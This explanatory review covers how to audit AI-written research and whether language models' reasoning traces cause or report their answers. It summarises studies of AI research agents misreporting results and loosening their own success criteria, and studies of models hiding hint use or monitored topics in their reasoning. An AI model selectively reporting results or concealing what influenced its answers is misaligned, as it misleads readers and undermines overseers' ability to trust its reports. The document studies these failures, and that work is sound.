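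ScientistOne also tags each number in its drafts with a line of the experiment log. Of 639 numbers, 627 matched their line, and most of the other 12 were software errors, such as reading "80GB" as an experimental result. But the check accepts any number within 5% of the logged one. In the earlier example of the image classifier, a claim of 81.2% accuracy would match a log line of 80%, because the whole improvement is smaller than the tolerance.

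The reference check tests only whether a cited source exists, not whether it supports the claim. On support, *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepTRACE, an evaluation of agents that search the literature and write reports. Between 40% and 80% of the agents' citations were accurate, depending on the system. If that range is representative, unsupported claims are a bigger problem than invented references.

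Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, looked more closely at whether papers match their code, using 188 projects released by an automated research system called AutoSOTA. They couldn't check the claims in 92 projects, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Models suggested possible problems and people verified them, which revealed at least one mismatch in 28 of the remaining 96 projects.

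| Problem | Count |
|---|---|
| The method's core steps differ from the description | 10 |
| Test data or answers leaked into training or tuning | 7 |
| The code lacks the claimed settings or fixes them arbitrarily | 4 |
| A described method or component is missing | 4 |
| A component exists but never does its job | 1 |
| The code contains typed-in results instead of computing them | 1 |
| The code uses invented or substituted data | 0 |
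| Other, such as undocumented settings | 6 |

Plain fabrication was rare. More often the agent had changed the method, perhaps to improve the score, and the paper didn't keep up.

Re-running the code would not have caught all of this. Of the 96 projects, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but 8 of those 33 still contained a mismatch between paper and code. The failures to reproduce also had different causes. For example, one project couldn't run in full because its trained-model file was actually a web page.

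Shen and colleagues built an automated auditor, ReAgent, that both reads and runs the code. For 78% of the 96 projects, it correctly judged whether there was a mismatch. An auditor that approved every project would have scored 71%, because 68 had no mismatch. The published rates imply that ReAgent found 23 of the 28 projects with mismatches and raised 16 false alarms. It is therefore useful for deciding which projects a person should check first, but not accurate enough to replace that person's review.

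### The cost of tracing a claim

A reader of one long AI-written report faces the same work without a team of auditors. Rasheed and colleagues argue that as research becomes cheap to generate, checking it becomes the bottleneck. They call an agent auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, using only the output, the cited sources and a graph that links the two. They propose four measures:

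- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of claim-source pairs in which the source really does imply the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- **Audit effort** is the average time, in minutes, that an expert needs to verify a claim.

In one illustration, a report draws three claims from four sources. Only one claim has a full path, so coverage is 1/3. One citation in four supports its claim, so soundness is 1/4. The report mentions none of the conflicts, so contradiction transparency is 0.

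Rasheed and colleagues argue that an activity log shows what an agent ran but doesn't link a claim to its evidence, so a reviewer has to reconstruct the link by hand. This is their reply to developers who object that ordinary logs are enough. They also argue that readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is right, in reply to the objection that larger models will make fewer mistakes. Both arguments are convincing. The measures are harder to apply than they look, though. Contradiction transparency is especially hard because someone has to find all the conflicts before calculating the share the system reported.

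They go too far in also expecting the graph to show why the agent reached its conclusions. A model writes the graph's entries for reasoning steps, and could do so after settling on the answer. The four measures cover support, conflict and effort, but none tests whether those steps influenced the answer.

### What a finished paper leaves out

A paper can mislead as a whole even when every citation in it checks out, because the agent chose what to include. In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven score failures, the writing model had summaries of many experiments and reported a score from a different version of the program than the one submitted. In one case, the logs contained real scores of 22.79 for the submitted version and 25.39 for another, and the paper reported 25.39.

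Leaving out failed attempts can mislead even more. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless changes to a program, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent reports only that one, the report is accurate but is very weak evidence of an improvement. This qualifies the reply that readers can check the support for an answer whatever caused it. How strongly a result supports a claim depends partly on how the agent selected it, and readers can't learn that from the result alone.

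Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, argue that a more capable reviewer wouldn't solve this. In their example, a set of results is missing one measurement file, which was required under one possible approved plan and optional under another. The right verdict differs between the two cases, but the reviewer sees the same material in both and can't tell them apart without the plan.

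Their remedy is a study contract, which a person approves before the agent runs anything. It fixes:

- the question and how far the claims may reach;
- the data, the methods under comparison, and the measures and decision rules;
- a list of the runs that should take place;
- the evidence that each claim will need;
- who approved the plan, and which changes the agent may make along the way.

The list of runs helps a reader detect omitted failures. If the contract lists 24 runs and only 20 succeed, a reader who sees just the successes might find nothing wrong with them, so the agent must account for all 24. Repeating a failed run doesn't add a new one to the list.

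The agent may propose changes to the contract but can't approve them, and any edit after approval breaks the link between the contract and the results. This closes a gap in the EviBound research loop, where agents could loosen their own success criteria after a failed check. Research can still be flexible, since a contract can allow an agent to abandon hopeless runs early if it states the rule in advance.

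As a demonstration, Waks and Glocker made eight pairs of study packages, each with one clean package and one containing a planted fault. Eighteen language models then judged the packages one at a time without seeing the contracts. Six faults left a visible contradiction, such as a claim about the outside world resting only on internal tests, and 16 to 18 models caught each one. The other two faults were omissions. Two models caught the failure to declare how the data was split, and one caught the absence of a required measurement file.

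A simple program with access to the contracts caught all eight faults, but the comparison with the models was uneven. The program also had a rule written for the particular fault in each package, while the models had instructions to abstain if they lacked information. Many abstained, and none labeled a faulty package clean. Abstaining was arguably the right response to a missing file that might have been optional. Waks and Glocker acknowledge all this, and their logical argument is stronger than the experiment.

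Contracts have weaknesses too. They rely on a log that the agent can't rewrite. An agent rewarded for approved claims might learn to propose studies so narrow that they can't fail. And much of what is needed to enforce rules about mid-study changes doesn't exist yet.

### Does the answer change when the evidence does?

The pump assistant reported that it first favoured pump A and switched to pump B after reading page 4. A tester can check whether page 4 influenced the answer in the same way as they would check a citation, by changing the page and seeing whether the assistant still chooses pump B.

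Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, set out how to do this. They write the relation they are looking for as

Δ*E* → Δ*Z* → Δ*B*

where Δ*E* is a change in the evidence, Δ*Z* is the resulting change in some intermediate decision that the tester can observe, such as a plan or a draft answer, and Δ*B* is the change in what the system does next. They want the response to have three qualities. It should be *relevant*, so that the system reacts to changes that matter and ignores the rest. It should be *specific*, so that a correction to the price changes the cost estimate and leaves the flow rate alone. And it should be *consistent* across similar cases.

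The best comparison starts several copies of the system from the same point and gives each one something different. For an assistant that currently favours pump B, the copies might look like this:

| New information | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The laboratory says it swapped the columns for pumps A and B | Switch to pump A |
| A second laboratory gets the same results as the first | Keep pump B |
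| The laboratory changes the logo on its report | Keep pump B |
| None | Keep pump B, apart from random variation |

A tester needs all of these because a system that ignores everything will pass the last three, while one that changes its answer at every opportunity will pass only the first.

The tester also has to distinguish revision from repeated guessing. If each independent attempt at a problem has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time, even if the system learns nothing from its failures. This can look like a system that improves by working out why it failed. Kim and Kim therefore want testers to fix the number of attempts and the amount of computation, or at least report them.

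They propose a parallel test across tasks. The tester changes the colours and positions in a puzzle while keeping its rule, then changes the rule while keeping the appearance as similar as possible. A system that has learned the rule should respond only to the second change.

The framework is a proposal and does not compare current models. Kim and Kim note, however, that an existing test, Belief-R, checks whether models revise a conclusion when new premises require it and keep it when they don't. Even a perfect result would show only that behaviour depends on the evidence in the right way, without identifying the process inside the network that produces this behaviour.

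### Correction with and without outside help

Many systems have a model review its own answer before anyone else sees it. Unlike in the tests above, the model receives no new evidence. Shen and colleagues list limited self-verification among the known weaknesses of language models and cite two 2024 papers whose titles state their conclusions: *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*.

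Both papers were written before the first reasoning models, so their findings may be out of date. The distinction in the second title is still useful. "Check the units on page 4" gives the pump assistant much more information than "check your work". An outside check helps most when it shows where the error is. A log or a re-run can sometimes do this, but a general request for self-criticism can't.

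Adding a second model as reviewer doesn't necessarily provide new evidence. Rasheed and colleagues observe that the reviewer in a research agent often works from the same material as the writer. It can check whether the paper is internally consistent, but it may miss a mistake that came from that shared material.

In an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, the predecessor of AI Scientist-v2, the agent's task was to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Its new method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The agent still wrote a paper claiming improved training efficiency, with the accuracy figures as the main evidence. In Kim and Kim's terms, the agent kept its hypothesis even though the evidence had changed.

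This single case from an early system shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. The cost measurements were available, and a link marking them as contradicting the claim would have exposed the problem. The graph proposed by Rasheed and colleagues has this kind of link, which EviGraph lacks.

### The same argument under a different name

A change of logo is clearly irrelevant to a pump's flow rate, but it is harder to judge whether the identity of a source is relevant. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises a preregistered experiment, whose plan Loi published before collecting the data. Five chat models and one specialised evaluator rated the strength of six texts on political questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The wording of each text stayed the same, but it appeared under different names in separate requests, which produced 2,976 ratings in total.

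Two of the texts concerned American AI policy. These are the average ratings from GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, when the prompt attributed them to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, or to the College Republicans:

| Text | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The text in each row is identical, but the gap between the columns is 0.28 in the first row and 0.02 in the opposite direction in the second. The effect of the organisation's name therefore depended on what that organisation was supposedly arguing. The difference between the gaps, called an interaction in statistics, is about 0.30. A preference for one organisation alone would have produced about the same gap in both rows, and a difference in quality between the texts alone would have raised the better text's ratings by the same amount in both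 columns.

On German and Swiss topics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed interactions above 0.05, the study's reference point for size. GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator stayed below it on every topic, though Loi warns that a small interaction doesn't prove that a system ignores sources. He also describes an earlier experiment by Germani and Spitale, in which a statement supporting Taiwan's independence got 85% agreement with no source attached and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China".

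Loi thinks models should sometimes take names into account. Readers often can't verify a claim, and then it matters who is making it and what they stand to lose by making it. If a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, its willingness to annoy its own supporters is some evidence that it found the case persuasive. When the whole argument is on the page and the question is how strong it is, the name should matter much less.

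But models seem to mix these questions together. In an earlier, exploratory set of conversations, Loi gave Claude Sonnet 4 an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt. The model rated it 0.65 with no source and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Its stated reason was that the attribution raised doubts about whether the position was authentic. In another conversation, the rating of an argument for relaxing the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal strictness. The stated reason was that the case must be strong to have changed his mind. The model's responses also supported judging arguments regardless of who makes them in one conversation and considering the source in another, with no explanation of when each rule applies.

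Those ratings came one after another within a conversation, so earlier answers may have affected later ones. The written explanations also may not reflect what produced the scores. Still, Loi's remedy would help anyone who designs a record. The record should have separate entries for whether the source would really hold this view, whether it is credible and whether the argument is strong, because these are different judgements.

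The log should likewise separate user pressure from new evidence. If the technician only asks "are you sure?", she adds no information about the pumps, so the assistant should keep its recommendation unless it rechecks the evidence and finds a mistake. If she writes that she has measured the site again and the lift is 16 metres, the assistant should reconsider, because page 4 supports pump B only for lifts up to 15 metres. An entry that reads "revised after user's message" would fit both cases, so the log needs to record what evidence the message contained.

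## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A tester can find out whether page 4 influenced the pump assistant by removing the page and asking again. Researchers run similar tests on the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes for itself. They cut, alter or replace parts of it and check whether the answer changes. On hard problems, the answer often depends on the trace. But models also write many steps that have almost no effect on the answer, and readers are bad at identifying them.

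### How text can carry a computation

A language model does only a limited amount of computation before it adds each token to the text and starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

where *S*₀ is the user's question, *M* is the model and ⊕ means "add to the end". Most software saves the earlier activations to avoid repeating work, but they contain nothing that the model couldn't recompute from the text. A calculation that is too long for one round therefore has to pass through the tokens.

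Levy and colleagues compare a model writing out its reasoning to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds she loses all memory of what she was doing, and in each interval she can read the board and add one word. She would probably write down intermediate results, leave out the mental arithmetic behind them, and use abbreviations that only she understands, so a visitor could easily misread the board.

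Their other example uses the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that extends the list one number at a time needs every earlier number, but the list doesn't contain the multiplications. Another program could add 10 to each number before storing it and subtract 10 when reading it. Its list would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would work just as well.

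This is why Levy and colleagues describe reasoning tokens as stored state. A state has to contain what the next round needs but, unlike an explanation, doesn't have to describe what the earlier rounds did. The same text can do both. When repeated division is used to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the first line gives the remainder 147, which the next line needs, and also shows where it came from. The mechanism doesn't guarantee this, though. Levy and colleagues think that real models probably use encodings more intricate than adding 10, but the Catalan example only shows that such encodings are possible.

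### Measuring what a step contributes

The causal importance of a step is the change in the answer's probability when somebody removes or alters that step, much like the attribution score for a document. Redundancy can hide a step's influence, as it can a document's. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small changes to the numbers in them. In both tests they compare the original step with an altered version, stop the model there, and read off its confidence in the answer it originally gave. For one step in the pump assistant's trace, the confidence in pump B might look like this:

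| | Step intact | Step altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The model hardly needs the step when everything before it is sound (first row), but can rely on it to reach the answer when the rest is unreliable (second row). The "True-Thinking Score" is the average of the two changes, ignoring their signs, or 0.21 here.

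Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, do not change the model's text. They let the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. The step's importance is the difference in how often the model reaches its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and that step made no difference. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This step exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, an importance of 0.42.

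The two methods can disagree because altering a step tests whether the answer depends on the step's content, while resampling tests whether reaching that step changed which answer the model was likely to give. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and gets the right answer from whatever point it resumes. Each step may be logically necessary, but resampling gives each one a score of zero because the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

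### Early tests with broken and meaningless traces

Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the first well-known tests of this kind. They cut traces short and asked for an immediate answer, and they inserted mistakes to see whether the answer would follow them. If neither change affects the answer, that suggests the model wrote its reasons after the fact. The results varied a great deal between tasks, and more capable models often relied less on their written reasoning. The experiments also gave evidence against the idea that traces help only by giving the model more computation.

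These models predate reasoning models. The following year, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) complicated the point about computation by finding that strings of dots could replace readable reasoning. Each extra token gives the network a little more computation, whatever the token is, so dots can help without carrying any content. The two findings are compatible because a model can use empty tokens under the right conditions, while ordinary models get most of their benefit from written reasoning in some other way.

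In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall, according to Quanta Magazine. A model trained only on correct traces also sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still reached the right solution.

Levy and colleagues describe such experiments as showing that researchers can *train* models to write irrelevant text and still answer accurately. So the text doesn't have to make sense to help, but a model with ordinary training may still depend on what its trace means.

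### Steps that hardly matter

Zhao and colleagues, at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested traces that models had written in the usual way. They called a step "decorative" if altering it changed the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point (a score of 0.005 or less). On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a much smaller model working on competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

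Many small effects might still add up, so Zhao and colleagues also removed steps in bulk. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. This is better evidence than the individual scores, and it counts against the view that none of the trace contributes to the answer.

They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on the shortened traces. The paper's figures show that the model's reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of 33%, although the paper claims 66%. Accuracy on the maths problems stayed at 88%.

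Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. In these cases the check was correct, but the model followed the altered numbers before it and gave a wrong answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the activations for the check, the model gave the right answer in up to 51% of these cases. The words were the same with and without the pattern, so a reader couldn't have told from them whether the model would use the check.

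"Decorative" is slightly stronger than the test supports. The model can still see the question, so it might work around an altered number that it used the first time. A low score therefore shows only that the model could do without the step. Zhao and colleagues call the score a probe, not a definitive account, and their work focuses on maths.

### Answers that arrive before the reasoning ends

One reason for a step to have no effect is that the model has already settled on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict the model's final answer to multiple-choice questions at each point in the trace, in three ways:

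- A probe, which is a small program trained on the model's activations, predicted the answer from those activations.
- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer on the spot.
- Another language model read the trace so far and reported which answer, if any, it had reached.

If the first two methods can predict the answer long before the third can, the model is writing as though it were undecided when its answer is already fairly predictable. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

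In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher from the first step to the last. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the answer didn't change.

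On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods by contrast started near chance and improved as the trace went on. To compare the two sets, Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which predictions from the activations and predictions from the text improved. Zero means that both improved at the same rate.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
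|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 almost perfectly fits the claim that hard questions produce genuine reasoning. GPT-OSS fits it only partly, since about half the gap remains. Even DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than it needed on the hard questions. When the researchers stopped it once the probe was 80% confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy with half the tokens.

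Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine smaller open-weight models on seven benchmarks in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. At each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had already committed to the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the trace. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the about 168,000 recorded mismatches, the estimate had stopped changing while the model went on writing.

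These percentages depend on some rough measurements. An answer counts as having arrived even if the trace mentions it only as one possibility, and the estimate can't detect commitment to a wrong answer. The interventions are more informative. Replacing the text of the late steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at one of the late steps also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. Some of that difference may arise because a later cut leaves more of the trace in place.

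It isn't clear whether larger models rely on their written reasoning more or less than smaller ones. Boppana and colleagues found more performative reasoning in larger models, which fits the result from Lanham and colleagues, while Zhao and colleagues found fewer decorative steps in them. The newer studies compare models that differ in more than size. Also, an answer being available early doesn't mean that the written steps have no effect. A large model may be able to produce the answer to an easy question immediately and still make good use of its written reasoning on a hard one.

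### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Du and colleagues tested whether language models could pick out the important steps from the text alone. Only about 2% of the steps written by a small Qwen model were important. Untrained judges did better than chance, but the best one scored between a ninth and a sixth of what a perfect judge could have scored, given the noise in the measurements.

Training helped, mostly on answers that were wrong. The researchers took the 0.5% of steps that each trained judge ranked highest and counted how many were really important:

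| Original answer | Judge's top picks that mattered | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

Judges' success on the wrong answers may be less impressive than it looks, because models often invented the wrong answer in the last step, and a judge can learn to flag that step without understanding the rest. When the answer was right, even judges trained on thousands of measured steps usually missed the steps that led to it.

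People also have difficulty identifying which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace affects a later one. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 native English speakers with university degrees the traces from simple maths problems. For each trace, participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of a target sentence. They saw the start of the replacement sentence as a hint.

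Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor familiarity with AI reasoning helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the popular choice was right 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) Accuracy also differed between the two models tested, at 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing.

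The questions were rather odd, however. In one trace, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the sentence that mattered to it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began by considering what it should find first, but it may well have reached the same total. The experiment shows that readers can't predict how the sentences in a trace depend on one another. It is weaker evidence that they misjudge what the final answer depended on, which is what a user of the pump assistant would want to know.

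### When the model needs the text

The main evidence on the other side comes from tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their paper's title, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Du and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

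Here, a trace as a whole is "necessary" for a particular model and task if the model can't do the task well without it. A trace can be necessary because the model can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Suppose the pump assistant has to add up the pressure losses in twelve sections of pipe, and each loss depends on the flow left over from the section before. If that is too much for one round, the assistant has to write down intermediate results, which gives readers of the trace a chance to see them. A larger model might manage the same sum in one round, and then the trace would no longer be necessary.

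Zhao and colleagues instead call a step necessary if altering it changes the answer while the earlier steps stay the same. By this definition, a trace can be necessary as a whole even when many of its steps are not. If the assistant writes each pressure loss twice, a tester could delete either copy without affecting the answer, but deleting the whole trace would make the answer wrong.

The results on difficulty mostly support Emmons and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1's traces tracked its activations closely on the graduate-level questions. Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one important step, while responses to school-level problems did so less often.

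Du and colleagues also report a result that seems to conflict with this. When they switched on a small model's reasoning mode, the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But their measure lets the model write out the rest of its reasoning before it answers, so a high value at the start could simply mean that the model reliably writes what it needs, as in their example of the logical expression.

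Li, Yang and colleagues found that, across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, written reasoning tended to improve accuracy more where its timing matched the activations less closely, with a correlation of −0.42. The pattern depends heavily on one planning benchmark, and a rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. It is also consistent with the claim about necessity, because a model may need the first half of its trace to find the answer and then write a second half that doesn't affect it. But it does mean that a trace can be very useful without showing when the model reached its answer.

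A trace can also be necessary for the answer without being readable. The program that stores 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 needs all of those numbers, but an observer who takes them at face value will be wrong about every one. "Struggle" also doesn't mean "fail", since Levy and colleagues cite the same paper by Emmons and colleagues for cases in which models kept relevant topics out of their traces.

### Should anyone call the traces thoughts?

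*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a position paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that words like "thinking" do harm because they encourage users to trust an answer when the text before it looks careful. It argues that these words also lead researchers to treat the length of a trace as a measure of effort, or to train models to write traces that read well. DeepSeek, for example, gave R1 extra training partly to stop it from mixing English and Chinese.

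The argument starts from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards correct final answers without checking the reasoning trace. This training reinforces any trace that precedes a correct answer, whether or not the trace makes sense.

Kambhampati and colleagues deny that the question and the trace together reliably lead to the answer by steps that a reader could follow as logic. This claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They accept that the tokens improve performance, and they do not object to research on how the tokens help the model. They exclude instructions to other software, such as a command to open a file, because these have a meaning outside the model. They also do not ask whether the reasoning resembles a human's.

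One of their examples is the "aha" that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes. A person says "aha" when something suddenly changes in her mind. They argue that the model has no such inner state to change, and that its next round of computation differs only in having one more token as input.

This part of the argument seems too quick, because the activations depend on the text and can shift sharply as it grows. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the programming language Python for which the probe at first favoured the answer for an older version. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between versions, and the probe switched to the right answer at around the same time. In general, an "aha" or a change of direction is only modest evidence of such a shift. Boppana and colleagues write that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's confidence moves a lot,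 but their figures show a weaker contrast, with 0.045 such moments per step in traces where the probe was less than fully confident and 0.020 where it was confident throughout.

Kambhampati's hypothesis, he told Quanta Magazine, is that the model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data. On this view, the trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory, where related words may help but the exact words hardly matter. The stored-state view also rejects a literal reading of the trace, but it implies that the model depends heavily on the trace's specific contents, even if people misread them. Evidence from maths problems fits a mixture of the two. Most steps can be changed with little effect on the answer, as the mumbling comparison suggests, but a few cannot, and removing those quickly ruins the answer.

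Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would. He said earlier critical results from Apple were wrong because they reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

His reply answers a different criticism. The Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Better accuracy in newer models would weaken that finding, but it wouldn't show that their traces produce their answers. Zhao and colleagues also tested models much newer than those in the Apple paper, and found that in most of them about a third or more of the steps still had little effect.

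Bubeck has a stronger point about how far these results apply to OpenAI's systems. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine, including the critics, accepted that results from small open models may not carry over to the leading commercial ones. OpenAI could settle part of the question by cutting and altering its models' raw reasoning traces, which outsiders can't get, and publishing how the answers change.

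## Does the written reasoning report what influenced the answer?

A trace can affect the answer and still leave out something else that affected it. Suppose the pump assistant's trace works through the flow rates, and altering those steps changes the assistant's choice. The name of pump B's maker may also have influenced the choice without appearing in the trace. Cutting or altering parts of the trace won't reveal this, because these tests can only change what the trace contains.

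Testers can check whether a trace reports an influence only if they know the influence was there, so they usually plant one.

### How the planted-hint test works

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
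4. Count how many of those traces say that the hint played a part.

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions with four options each, and 200 answers move to the hinted option. If 50 of those 200 traces mention the hint, the raw score is 50/200, or 25%.

Some of the 200 answers would have moved to the hinted option by chance, and a trace shouldn't be marked down for omitting a hint that had no effect. The tester can use the answers that moved to other options to estimate how many. If 40 answers moved to the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, that is 20 per option. So about 20 of the 200 probably reached the hinted option by chance, and the corrected score is 50/180, or 28%.

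This correction assumes that chance moves spread evenly over the options. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a reason to doubt this ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 graduate-level science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first try, then got 16 of those right on the second. If a hint pointing to the right answer had moved 40 of those 52 answers, and 10 traces had mentioned it, the raw score would be 25%. Excluding the 16 answers that would probably have moved anyway, the score would be 10/24, or 42%.

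### What the hint tests found

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). In one version, the real question followed worked examples whose correct options all had the same letter. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people use the result, explains the logic. The experimenters compared similar cases that differed in one biasing feature, which changed the answers but didn't appear in the traces. If the question influenced the answer only through what the trace openly stated, a feature missing from the trace couldn't have changed the answer.

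Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, ran the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint:

- the user suggests an answer;
- an earlier turn in the conversation shows the model giving that answer;
- a black square marks the correct option in the examples and the hinted option in the question;
- data attached to the question lists the answer;
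- the prompt includes grading code that reveals the answer;
- a note says that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out a hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rate of disclosure at first, but it levelled off far below 100%. Training that made a model use hints more often didn't make it mention them more often.

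These percentages also depend on the counting method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared a keyword search, a keyword search combined with a language model, and a separate language model as judge, and concluded that a single figure such as R1's 39% doesn't measure an objective property of the model. For example, a trace that mentions the professor only while double-checking its answer could reasonably be counted as faithful or unfaithful.

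The test is also getting harder to run. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, and Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Opus 4. The leading models of 2026 still follow some planted hints, but outside testers see only summaries of their reasoning. When a summary doesn't mention a hint, testers can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

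### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning also omits influences on the answer when researchers haven't planted odd cues. The study used 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" The researchers filtered out pairs for which the same answer to both questions could be defensible, then asked each question ten times.

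Gemini 2.5 Flash received one such pair of questions about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered no, and its written reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

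A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. Its answers to that whole group of questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. It also had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
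| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

R1's 0.37% is consistent with the hint test, in which its reasoning didn't mention the hint 61% of the time. The hint test counts only cases in which a known influence changed the answer, while the 0.37% is a share of all pairs, including the vast majority in which no bias did visible harm.

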